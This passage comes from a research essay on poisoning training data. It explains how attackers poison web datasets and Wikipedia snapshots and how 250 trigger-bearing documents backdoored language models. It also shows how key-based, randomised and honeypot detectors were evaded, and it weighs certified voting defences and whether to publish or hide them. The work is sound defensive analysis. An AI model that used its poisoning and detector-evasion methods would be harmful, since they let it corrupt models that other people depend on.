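Wikipedia has a similar weakness. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. Articles are copied into each snapshot in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, and the poison stays in the snapshot even after a volunteer removes it from the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, although bans and limits on editing would lower that figure. They also searched two image datasets for signs that somebody had already bought domains to poison them, and found none.

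Both attacks work because the data are checked at the wrong time. The remedies correct the timing, and neither has to be secret. The curator of an image list can publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the picture does. Six of the datasets now include hashes. Discarding images that do not match their hashes also loses harmless ones. Of 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. For Wikipedia, the paper suggests holding each snapshot back and applying trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

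A company that downloads the pictures and filters its saved copy still acts after the attacker. It loses this advantage if it relies on the curator's earlier check or downloads the pictures again after filtering.

### Several defences at once, and 250 documents

An attacker who has to plant poison before the company chooses a training method can still prepare for more than one choice. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) presents poison designed to work whether or not the company uses adversarial training. On photographs of faces, it lowered accuracy from 89% to 27% under standard training and from 81% to 41% under adversarial training. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023) suggests that an attacker could list the methods a company might use, design poison for each, and plant a mixture.

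Splitting the poison makes sense only if a small portion is enough to work, which may be the case for language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

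The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which for the same model would be about 155,000 documents of that length. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned existing models, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

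This makes it easy to prepare for several defences. An attacker could write 250 documents to evade each of ten likely filters and still supply only 0.0016% of the text. Planting more documents also raises the share that a late filter has to catch. A filter that catches 150 of 250 documents, or 60%, leaves 100, which were too few to create the backdoor in these tests. To leave only 100 of 2,500, it has to catch 2,400, or 96%. The threshold surely differs for other backdoors, and a larger batch is easier to notice.

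Anthropic nevertheless calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker chooses the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model. It also argues that the main obstacle was always getting a particular page into the training data, not the number of documents needed, since an attacker who could guarantee one page's inclusion could make that page longer. This is reasonable, but Carlini and colleagues designed their attacks to provide that guarantee, at least for some datasets. Where those attacks work, further attempts take little money or effort.

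The study does not show whether the backdoors would matter in a finished product. Gibberish is a mild form of harm, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They did find that more training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. A company can also do this training after the poison is in place, without finding the poison first.

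### When a late defence is only a delay

A late defence is a real advantage when the company has a fixed copy of the data and applies the defence before anyone relies on the model. Suppose the road-sign company collected its 10,000 photographs last year and will train on them once. The poisoner cannot respond to whichever filter the company now picks. The company could even publish the filter on the day it trains, because the photographs are already on its disks. Secrecy mattered only while attackers could still change the photographs, and even then a filter that had not yet been chosen needed no secrecy.

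It is more of a delay if the company collects new photographs and retrains every three months. After each release, the poisoner can try the yellow sticker on the new model and, if nothing happens, plant something different. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% in a year, and
1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72% in three years.

A poisoner who learned from each failure would do better than this. Keeping the filter unannounced slows that learning, but Swire's conditions for useful secrecy are met less fully with each release.

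The company can also search all its old data again whenever a better filter appears, and retrain without whatever it finds. If filters improve, older photographs become safer to use than newer ones, so the company could quarantine new photographs for some months before using them, much like the delayed Wikipedia snapshot. The delay would matter little for the sign reader, because road signs change slowly, but it would matter more for a language model that has to know about recent events.

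None of this helps people who already have the model. If a company has let others download its sign reader and then uses a new scanner to find a backdoor in it, the company can publish a clean version, but it cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

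## Defences that need no hidden design: keys, randomness and guarantees

A company that keeps retraining its model must sometimes act before the attacker does, and a filter that relies on a secret design is slow to replace. It would be safer to publish the method and hide only a key, a random number that the company can change at any time. A defence that worked with nothing hidden would be safer still. Researchers have tried both approaches, but most defences with keys protect trained models against altered inputs rather than training data against poisoning.

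### Hiding a key instead of a design

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) adds a block that depends on a secret key to an image classifier. The attacker may know the architecture, have the training and test data, and see the classifier's answer to any input, but cannot see inside the block. A gradient-based attack must therefore use an approximation. The paper reports good results against well-known attacks under these conditions, but does not test an attacker who has the key. This omission is reasonable because a cipher also fails once an attacker has its key.

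Replacing a key can be harder in a trained model than in a cipher. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) sets limits on a network's activations and treats an input that breaks them as an attack. The key selects which function of the activations the limits apply to, and the paper recommends changing the key to counter white-box attacks. But the network has to learn to stay within the limits, so changing the key requires another training run.

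*Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) measures its key as cryptographers do, by counting the possible keys. The defence cuts each image into blocks, shuffles the pixels of every block into the same secret order, and trains the model on the shuffled images. That order is the key, and a block of n pixels has n! possible orders. This gives only 24 keys for a two-by-two block, but about 2 × 10¹³ for four by four and 10⁸⁹ for eight by eight.

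These numbers overstate the protection, because the attacker does not need the right key. A message decrypted with a nearly correct key is normally gibberish, but an attacker who has 14 of 16 pixels in the right place may still get a useful gradient. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) tested three attacks that don't require the key. The attacker can guess a key and treat it as correct, average the gradient over 30 random keys, or train a surrogate model with their own key and hope that the attack transfers. The paper reports that its defence withstood all three. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) acknowledged that carefully designed adaptive attacks could defeat an earlier key-based defence that had seemed effective, and proposed a successor.

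The size of a key hinders only attackers who search for it by trial and error. To find out how much protection the key gives, a tester has to look for the most damaging attack that doesn't require the key, which takes as much ingenuity as any other adaptive test.

A key for a poisoning filter can be weak for a similar reason. In the earlier road-sign example, a filter with a radius of 10 let an attacker who supplied 3% of a class shift its average by 0.3. Suppose the company publishes its method but draws the radius at random between 8 and 10 after collecting the data. The attacker's best choice is to put all the poison at a distance of 8, where it always passes, which shifts the average by 0.24. A fixed, public radius of 8 would have limited the attacker to the same shift. Compared with that fixed radius, the secret draw only reduces the number of good photographs the company discards on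 average.

### When the attacker can try again

Some defences make a new random draw for every input. An attacker who knows the method still can't predict the draw, but may be able to keep trying until a draw lets the attack succeed. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

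If an altered image fools the defence with probability p on each try, the defence holds n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a defence makes a fresh random draw for each query and an image has a 5% chance of fooling it each time, sending that image 50 times gives the attacker a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% chance of at least one success. The attacker only needs to see the returned label, and doesn't have to improve the image between tries or know anything about the model. If the defender instead made one random draw and kept it, the same image would get the same answer every time, so the attacker's chance would stay at 5% however often they sent it.

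The formula applies to a single image with its own p. If a 5% average meant that one image in 20 always got through and the others never did, sending the same image repeatedly would not help the attacker. An attacker who needs only one success, with any image, can send 50 different images to the fixed version. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is again 92%. Fixing the draw therefore helps most when the attacker needs a particular input to pass, such as a certain phishing page.

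Lucas and colleagues measured how repeated tries affect randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. As the number of tries rose, the random version became less robust than one with fixed noise, even with the 100 copies per vote that the method's inventors had used.

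They also checked whether fixing the noise made three defences easier to attack. Randomised smoothing was equally robust with fixed and random noise once each vote used about five noisy copies of the image. A defence that cleans images with an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks, had nearly the same robustness either way. But DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with an image generator, became easier to attack. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with random noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. With three patterns, it did as well as with random noise.

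Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the processing rather than the randomness, and advise designers to avoid randomness where they can. Their evidence supports this for the first two defences, whose noise does not need to be unpredictable. For DiffPure, removing the randomness would weaken the defence by 21 points on this test, unless the randomness had only confused the attack and made the original look stronger than it was.

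Poisoners cannot retry so easily, because each new random draw requires a training run. If a poisoner had a 5% chance each time and the company retrained every three months, the chance of success within a year would be 19%, and 50 tries would take over 12 years. With daily retraining, 50 tries would take less than two months. Detectors that screen inputs as they arrive are more exposed to repeated attempts. For example, if STRIP picks its clean images at random, an attacker whose trigger fails can show the same trigger again.

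### Honeypots as a planted secret

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) proposed a defence whose secret is a weakness planted by the model's owner, called a trapdoor. It is a backdoor, triggered by a faint pattern, that makes the model output a label the owner wants to protect. An attacker who searches for a small change that produces that label should then find the trapdoor, because it is easier to reach than any natural weakness.

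The owner records the trapdoor's signature S, the average of the model's activations on images that contain it. If g(x) stands for the activations on a new input x, the detector rejects x when

cos(g(x), S) > φ,

where the cosine is 1 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction, and φ is a threshold that the owner sets to limit false alarms. With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94% of the adversarial examples from six existing attacks, with 5% false alarms. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about one percentage point.

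In Shan and colleagues' basic threat model, the attacker has the model and all its parameters but not the detector or the training data. They wrote that if an attacker obtained the secret, the owner could reset both the trapdoor and the detector. On that account, the trapdoor and its signature are a key, because they can be replaced.

Nicholas Carlini tested this claim after a conference had accepted the paper. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) describes an attack that alternates between two goals. While the model still labels the image correctly, the attacker changes the image to cause a wrong label, using only the part of each step that does not make the image more detectable. Once the label is wrong, the attacker reduces the similarity to S. Detection fell to 0%, even at a 10% false-alarm rate. Carlini took two and a half hours from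 first reading the code to completing the attack.

That attack used the signature, so it resembles breaking a cipher with a stolen key. But Carlini also found a way to do without it. The defence works only if ordinary attacks produce images that resemble the trapdoor. An attacker can therefore run an ordinary attack A on many images and average the activations,

Ŝ = average of g(A(x)),

to get an estimate of the signature, and then use Ŝ in place of S. The owner can replace the trapdoor, but the new model will give away the new signature in the same manner. By the standard in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the trapdoor is not an acceptable secret, since the attacker can extract it and the owner has to retrain the model to replace it.

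Shan and colleagues reported both attacks in their final paper and tried a repair that is closer to a real key. The detector compares only a random 5% of the activations, and the owner can easily switch to a different 5%. On handwritten digits, this cut the success rate of the attack that used the signature from nearly 90% to about 40%. They described the results as preliminary, and a 40% success rate is still high.

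Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, then attacked a version of the defence that ignores a random sample of activations. On CIFAR-10, with the detector set to a 5% false-alarm rate, their attack succeeded 100% of the time, compared with the 2% success rate originally reported. The defence's inventors confirmed that the images evaded detection. Because the attacker had full access to the detector, these tests do not show whether keeping the sample secret and changing it often would have helped, but they do show that any remaining protection would have to come from that secrecy.

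*Training with Honeypots* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It trains a model on decoy answers of little practical use, so that attacks that get past its refusals tend to produce decoys instead of harmful answers. The paper tests this defence with adaptive attacks and describes the difficulty of choosing decoys. Obvious nonsense may be too unlike real harmful answers to divert an attack, while realistic decoys may give attackers some of what they wanted.

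### A vote in which each sample counts once

Deep Partition Aggregation, from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, needs no secret. It is a certified defence, with a mathematical guarantee against every attack within a stated limit. It makes no attempt to find the poison, so the proof that no detector can catch every backdoor does not stand in its way. The procedure is short:

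1. Compute a hash of each training sample, a whole number that depends only on that sample. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
2. Divide the hash by k and use the remainder to put the sample in one of k parts. With k = 250, a photograph whose pixels add up to 1,234,567 has remainder 67 and goes into part 67.
3. Train a separate model on each part.
4. Show every new input to all k models and return the label with the most votes.

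The hash of a sample must not depend on the other samples. If the company dealt out its photographs in order, one insertion near the start would move all the later ones to different parts and could affect every model. Training must also give the same result whenever the data is the same, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples in each part and fix the random seed. They use the number of the part as its seed, which anyone can know.

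One inserted photograph then enters one part, so it can change only one model and therefore at most one vote. The same is true of a removed photograph. Suppose label A wins with n_A votes and a rival B has n_B. At worst, each insertion or removal switches one vote from A to B, which narrows the gap by two. After r of them, the gap is at least

n_A − n_B − 2r.

A still wins if this is positive. If it is zero, the result may depend on the rule for ties, which favours the label with the lower class number. Let t_B be 1 if B has a lower number than A, and 0 otherwise. A is then safe from B as long as n_A − n_B − 2r ≥ t_B. Since this has to hold for every rival, the guarantee is

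r ≤ ⌊ (n_A − max over B of (n_B + t_B)) / 2 ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose the road-sign company trains 250 models, and 160 classify a photograph as "stop", 60 as "speed limit" and 30 as something else. If "stop" has the lower class number, the guarantee covers (160 − 60)/2 = 50 insertions or removals. Switching 50 votes from "stop" to "speed limit" would leave each with 110, and "stop" would win the tie. If "speed limit" has the lower number, it would win that tie, so the guarantee is (160 − 61)/2 = 49.5, rounded down to 49.

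Altering a photograph counts as two changes, because it may change the photograph's hash and move it to another part, so it can affect two models. A guarantee against 50 changes therefore covers 50 added photographs but only 25 altered ones. The attacker in the original road-sign example pasted yellow squares onto 100 existing photographs, which counts as 200 changes. With k models, even a unanimous vote can't guarantee protection against more than k/2 changes, so the company would need at least 400 models, each trained on about 25 of its 10,000 photographs.

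An attacker who knows the hash, the seeds, the training data and every model can adjust a few pixels so that each poisoned photograph lands in a part of their choice. The guarantee still holds, because it already assumes that every poisoned photograph reaches a different model and takes over its vote.

A key can still add something on top. Suppose the company mixes a secret random number into the hash, so that the attacker cannot choose where the poison lands. Several poisoned photographs will then fall into the same part, and others will reach models that already vote for "speed limit". With 160 votes against 60, the attacker wins once the poison has reached more than a share f of the parts, where

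160(1 − f) = 60 + 190f, so f = 2/7 ≈ 29%.

An attacker who does not know the hash needs about 84 photographs on average to reach 29% of 250 parts at random, instead of the 51 that one who knew it would need in the worst case. If the secret number leaks, the company can replace it by retraining. The guarantee of 50 still holds in the meantime because it does not depend on secrecy.

The company can use the guarantee without having clean data. It counts the votes of the models it has, some of which may already be poisoned. If the attacker added at most 50 of the photographs, training without them would have given the same answer. Even then, the answer may be wrong for other reasons.

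*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that such votes also protect against backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't work on a model trained without the poison. The company can count the votes on a stop sign with a yellow sticker as it can on a plain one. The protection doesn't extend to a sticker that covers so much of the sign that models trained without the poison misread it too, but an attacker who uses one doesn't need a backdoor.

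### What the guarantee costs

Each model trains on only a small part of the data, which makes it less accurate. The table shows results from Levine and Feizi. The number of changes is the largest for which at least half of the test images received both the right label and a guarantee. Training times are totals for one graphics processor, though the models can train in parallel.

| Data | Models (k) | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes covered | Training time |
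|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 5.0 hours |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
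| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

Adding models raises the ceiling of k/2 but can lower the guarantee itself, because weaker models disagree more. On the traffic signs, going from 50 models to 100 cut the number of changes covered from 20 to 4. Even 20 changes are only 0.05% of the 39,209 training images, or ten altered photographs. The method works much better on digits, which are easy enough to learn from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, its 70% accuracy is far below the 94% or so that an ordinary network can reach. The company also has to run all k models on each sign its product reads.

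A better method may not be able to avoid most of this drawback. The "lethal dose" conjecture, from *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), says that if a task takes at least n clean samples to learn, no method can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned samples among N. Splitting the data into N/n parts, each just large enough to learn from, gets within a constant factor of that limit. If the conjecture is true, the way to get stronger guarantees is to find models that learn from fewer examples. A constant factor can still matter in practice, and *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improved the guarantees by letting each sample contribute to several overlapping training sets.

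The guarantee covers many more changes if the attacker can change only labels. In that case, Levine and Feizi let every model learn general features from all the images and use only the labels in its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, a thousand models kept 89.0% accuracy with a guarantee covering 392 changed labels, where the general method had covered nothing. For traffic signs, 400 models kept 95.8% accuracy with a guarantee covering 176 changed labels. The road-sign company could not use this version against pasted squares, because it assumes the images are unaltered.

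These guarantees don't help a customer who receives a finished model, because they depend on how the owner trained the models, which the customer usually can't check. A dishonest supplier could deliver 250 models that all contain the same backdoor and vote unanimously for the attacker's label.

### Guarantees in 2025 and 2026

Levine and Feizi assume that a single poisoned sample can take over a model, which is often far too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many changed labels it would take to switch each model's vote. Suppose ten models vote seven to three, ties go to the leader, and every model would need 30 changed labels to switch. The attacker has to switch three models to change the outcome. The older guarantee assumes that one changed label can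 switch a model, so it covers only two changed labels. Switching three models would actually take 90, so the new guarantee covers 89.

With this method, the guarantee for ten models on CIFAR-10 held up to a median of 219 changed labels, compared with 173 for a thousand models of the same type. Levine and Feizi had reported 392 with a different type of model, but the result shows that a strong guarantee doesn't always require hundreds of models. One model trained on the undivided data kept some guaranteed accuracy up to 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the data, whereas Levine and Feizi's method had given no guarantee for any image beyond 500. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, which behave like a simpler kind of model, and real networks approach that behaviour as they get wider. It also covers only changes to labels.

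*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) also analyses training instead of dividing the data. It assumes the attacker knows the architecture, data, settings and starting parameters. The paper suggests combining this approach with voting. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that existing bounds on how far poisoned data can move a model's parameters become too loose to be useful after a few training steps, especially with many classes.

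Voting works poorly where labels are scarce. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, studied models that classify the points of a network from their connections. On one common dataset, dividing the labels among 80 models cut accuracy from about 79% to about 40%. With 281 models, each had four labels on average for seven classes. The researchers had each model guess the labels and connections missing from its part of the data and train on those too, which improved both the accuracy and the guarantees. Each model guesses only from its own part, so a poisoned label still affects only one vote.

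Large pretrained models ease the shortage because they need few examples to learn a new task. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) adapts models that already connect images with text, and reports 96% guaranteed accuracy on one image benchmark with three poisoned samples. Three is a small number in absolute terms, but not relative to the few examples such a model learns from.

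Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended voting to language models. They split 50,000 examples of requests and matching software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a small language model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to add or remove at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the data, to make the vote choose a different valid tool call. That is almost the maximum for 500 models, so they must have been nearly unanimous. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3, although enough processors in parallel would remove the delay.

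Longer answers are harder to guarantee because a change to one word affects all the words after it. Ghitu and Wicker also trained groups of 20 models on human preferences between answers. With nine changes to the data, an ordinary vote among the models could guarantee even the first token (a word or piece of a word) in only 10% to 46% of answers, depending on the model. Guarantees against one particular harmful answer were stronger, because the attacker then has to produce specific words rather than any change.

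The same models did much better against an existing backdoor attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any guarantee covered. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model but less than 6% against the vote. However, this was only a static test, and an attacker who knew about the vote could try to spread the poison across as many parts as possible.

To rule out known attacks on a language model, a guarantee would have to cover many poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues needed 250 for their backdoor, and covering that many takes a vote among at least 500 models. This is feasible when each model needs only a brief fine-tuning run, but hardly when each is a large model trained from scratch. Fine-tuned models, however, would all start from the same pretrained model. If that model already has a backdoor, all 500 may inherit it, and the guarantee does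 not apply because it covers only the fine-tuning data.

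## Whether openness gets weaknesses fixed sooner, and how long secrets last

Most companies will keep using filters and detectors that have no guarantees, and some of these will fail. The harm depends on who finds the weakness first and whether the owner can fix it. Security researchers have long argued that publishing a design gets its flaws fixed sooner. Nearly all their evidence comes from ordinary software, where a programmer can usually fix a flaw once someone reports it.

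### The case for publishing code

Hoepman and Jacobs (2008), in *Increased security through open source*, extended Kerckhoffs's principle from a system's design to its program code. They define a system's security by the number and severity of its flaws. Exposure is the likelihood of a successful attack, which also depends on what attackers know and how attractive the target is. Risk combines exposure with the damage an attack would do. Publishing the code adds no flaws, so it does not change security, but it raises exposure at first because attackers can find existing flaws more easily.

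Hoepman and Jacobs expect later effects to outweigh that rise. Users can find and fix flaws in open code themselves and share the fixes, while users of closed code have to wait for a vendor that may take months or may no longer exist. Hoepman and Jacobs cite evidence that patches for open-source software come out almost twice as fast, which would halve the time attackers have. They also expect programmers to take more care when strangers will read their work.

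Closed code also tends to leak. Source code for some of Diebold's voting machines appeared on the Internet, and researchers who studied it found serious programming errors. Parts of the code for Microsoft's Windows NT also became public, and the first attack based on it followed within days. Owners of closed systems may therefore underestimate their exposure.

Some of the objections to openness that Hoepman and Jacobs list are hard to dismiss. An attacker needs only one flaw, while the defender has to fix them all, and attackers may be the only people who bother to read the code. Their figure for patching speed comes from a 2001 article, and the rest of their case for openness is mostly reasoning. They also limit their argument to general-purpose computers, because owners often cannot update the software embedded in other devices. The argument might therefore not cover a sign reader built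 into cars, even if the company can easily change the filter it uses in training.

### When openness helps both sides equally

Swire's model compares how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, proved in 2002 that under ideal conditions disclosure helps both equally. He announced the result in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* and explained it further in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

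Anderson started from models of how software becomes more reliable with testing. Suppose a flaw shows up in a share ε of random tests. The chance that it is still undiscovered after t tests is about e^(−εt). Testers find the obvious flaws first, so a well-tested program contains mostly obscure ones, and the model puts the density of flaws with rate ε at about k/ε, where k depends on the quality of the original code. The rate at which further tests reveal flaws is then

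∫ ε · (k/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = k/t.

Doubling the testing therefore halves the rate at which anyone, including an attacker, finds another flaw. Now suppose the owner hides the code, which makes every flaw λ times harder to find for testers and attackers alike. Each ε becomes ε/λ, and the rate is

∫ (ε/λ) · (k/ε) · e^(−εt/λ) dε = (k/λ) · (λ/t) = k/t.

The λ cancels out. Attackers need longer to find any particular flaw, but the testers have also left more flaws for them to find.

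The result changes if the owner's staff test with the code and attackers work without it. The attackers' rate is then k/(λt), so secrecy helps by a factor of λ. Anderson thinks this advantage soon disappears in commercial software, because tens of thousands of outside users without the code end up doing most of the testing. That reason doesn't apply to a poisoning filter that exists only inside one company, because it has no outside users.

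The same model gives a rough test of whether that company should publish. Suppose its engineers test the filter for t hours, and publication would attract r more hours of testing by outsiders who report what they find. An attacker's rate of discovery is k/(λt) if the filter stays hidden and k/(t + r) if it is public, so publication is safer only if

r > (λ − 1)t.

Anderson cites an estimate that λ lies between 3 and 5 for mature software. With λ = 4 and 1,000 hours of internal testing, publication would have to attract more than 3,000 hours of outside work. A filter that many companies use might attract that much, but one company's own filter probably would not, since researchers seldom re-test even defences published at leading conferences.

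Anderson's theorem assumes that flaws are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that the owner fixes them at once. He did not expect real systems to meet these conditions, and meant the theorem to draw attention to the exceptions that matter. Some of these exceptions favour attackers whether or not the code is open. If a program has a million flaws that each take a billion hours to find on average, an attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so the chance that the defender has already fixed the attacker's flaw is only 0.1%.

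Outside testing has little value if its results go unused, and repair can be slow. IBM used to fix a flaw in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported it, and when Anderson wrote, most network attacks exploited flaws that already had a patch.

Filters for training data fit the theorem poorly because their flaws are few and not independent. A filter usually relies on one or two assumptions, such as that poisoned data lies far from honest data. An attacker who can make that assumption false does not need to find another flaw.

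### The banks' PIN processors

Anderson's example of related flaws is the processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. Their design was obscure. Some manuals were online, but few people outside the payment industry paid attention to them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, when the technology had been in use for well over a decade. Many more soon followed and made the processors largely ineffective.

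In February 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction against reporting weaknesses that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed as expert witnesses at a trial. They had published their attacks in the days before the hearing because of the threat of that order, and their technical report received more than 110,000 downloads.

The banks went many years without a published attack, which could be cited in favour of obscurity, but nobody outside the industry could tell whether criminals had found some of the weaknesses earlier. The lack of scrutiny also meant that the flaws came to light almost together, when banks already depended on the design. Early attacks would have been embarrassing, but the designers could have learned from them before the processors were in wide use.

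### Who chooses to examine a hidden system

Anderson's model treats discovery as random, whereas *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, by In-Uck Park of the University of Bristol and Sunoo Park of New York University, models searchers who choose which systems to examine. Honest searchers report flaws so that owners can fix them, and malicious ones exploit or sell them. Both groups have the same range of skills, but malicious searchers tend to expect larger rewards. Examining a closed system has a cost k, while examining an open one is free. The first searcher to find a flaw in a system gets the reward.

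In a simplified case, two equally skilled searchers each pick one of two poisoning filters to examine, one public and one hidden. Each searcher has a 20% chance of being malicious, and neither knows whether the other is. Examining the hidden filter costs $1,000. Being first is worth $1,500 to an honest searcher and $10,000 to a malicious one. If both pick the same filter, each has a 50% chance of being first. A searcher who picks a filter alone is certain to be first.

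Let q be the probability that the other searcher picks the hidden filter. The chance of winning is 1 − q/2 for the hidden filter and (1 + q)/2 for the public one, so choosing the hidden filter raises the chance by ½ − q. A searcher whose reward is V therefore prefers it if

V(½ − q) > $1,000.

An honest searcher gains at most $750 and always picks the public filter. Only malicious searchers might pick the hidden one, so q is at most 20%, and each of them gains at least $10,000 × 0.3 = $3,000 by picking it. Malicious searchers therefore never look at the public filter. One of them wins the hidden filter if at least one of the two searchers is malicious, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8² = 36%.

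The table shows what happens with smaller rewards for malicious searchers, if both searchers follow the same strategy.

| Malicious searcher's reward | How often malicious searchers pick the hidden filter | Malicious searcher wins hidden filter | Nobody examines hidden filter | Malicious searcher wins public filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,800 | never | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| $2,100 | 12% of the time | 5% | 95% | 18% |
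| $10,000 | always | 36% | 64% | 0% |

Park and Park prove that when searchers vary in skill and the malicious reward is at least 2k, the winner of the closed system is more likely to be malicious than the winner of the open one. This result applies only when both systems have a winner. A reward of $2,100 meets the reward condition, and every winner of the hidden filter is malicious. But the hidden filter rarely has a winner, so it is still much safer than the open one.

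Their main theorem deals with this by adding more searchers. Each has a motivation z and gains zV from winning a system of value V. If P_C and P_O are the searcher's chances of winning a closed and an open system, the searcher prefers the closed one when

z(V_C P_C − V_O P_O) > k.

Only highly motivated searchers put in the effort k to examine a closed system, and they are more likely than other searchers to be malicious. As long as anyone examines a closed system, malicious searchers win more than their share of the value in closed systems and less than their share in open ones, however many searchers there are. If there are enough searchers, and very high motivation is sufficiently more common among malicious ones, an honest searcher is more likely to be the first to find a weakness in any open system than in any closed one, and a malicious searcher is less likely to be.

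"Enough" searchers can be a small number. Park and Park considered one open and one closed system of equal value, with 20% of searchers malicious. If honest searchers were on average half as motivated as malicious ones, 28 searchers were enough for every cost and range of skills they tried. If honest searchers were 95% as motivated, the number ranged from 15 to 4,303, depending on the cost and the range of skills. These are upper limits, so fewer searchers may be enough. An operating system easily attracts that many people, but a road-sign company's filter might attract only two or three.

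Park and Park's result assumes that open systems are free to examine, which guarantees that every searcher examines something. They acknowledge that the result does not automatically hold if examining open systems takes everyone even a little time or money, because only very motivated people might then examine any system. They expect it to hold for realistic numbers of searchers, but have not proved this. Testing a poisoning filter takes at least one training run per attempt, so it is seldom free, although the proof still works if some honest searchers can work for free.

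The theorem also compares systems that exist side by side, but an owner has to decide whether to open a closed one. In the two-filter example, the public filter is safe at the $10,000 reward partly because the hidden one draws malicious searchers away. If the second company published too, and searchers divided themselves evenly, a malicious searcher would win each filter 15% of the time. Publishing would cut the second company's risk from 36% to 15% if the malicious reward were $10,000, but raise it from 5% to 15% if the reward were $2,100. Publishing helps most when the target is valuable enough that attackers would study it anyway.

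AI may change who searches for weaknesses. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) observes that AI systems let unskilled people carry out attacks, and that these people often don't belong to a profession whose norms might restrain them. With more people searching, it is easier to reach the number of searchers the theorem requires. But if the newcomers are mostly malicious, attacks on open systems will rise too, even if closed systems remain worse off.

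### Weaknesses with no known repair

Park and Park count a win for the honest side as good for security because the owner can then fix the flaw. Their model does not cover what happens after discovery, but they note that developers are already struggling to check and repair flaws as fast as AI tools find them, and that the backlog is growing.

When somebody reports a flaw in a machine-learning defence, there may be no patch to install. Suppose a filter assumes that poisoned data looks unusual, and a researcher publishes a method for making poisoned data that looks ordinary. The company using the filter then needs a defence based on a different assumption, and attackers can use the published method in the meantime.

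The two-filter example can include this problem. Suppose the second company publishes its filter, and can repair a share s of the weaknesses that honest searchers then make public. An honest searcher wins the filter 60% of the time and a malicious one 15% of the time. If attackers exploit every weakness that the company can't repair, the chance of harm is

0.15 + 0.60(1 − s).

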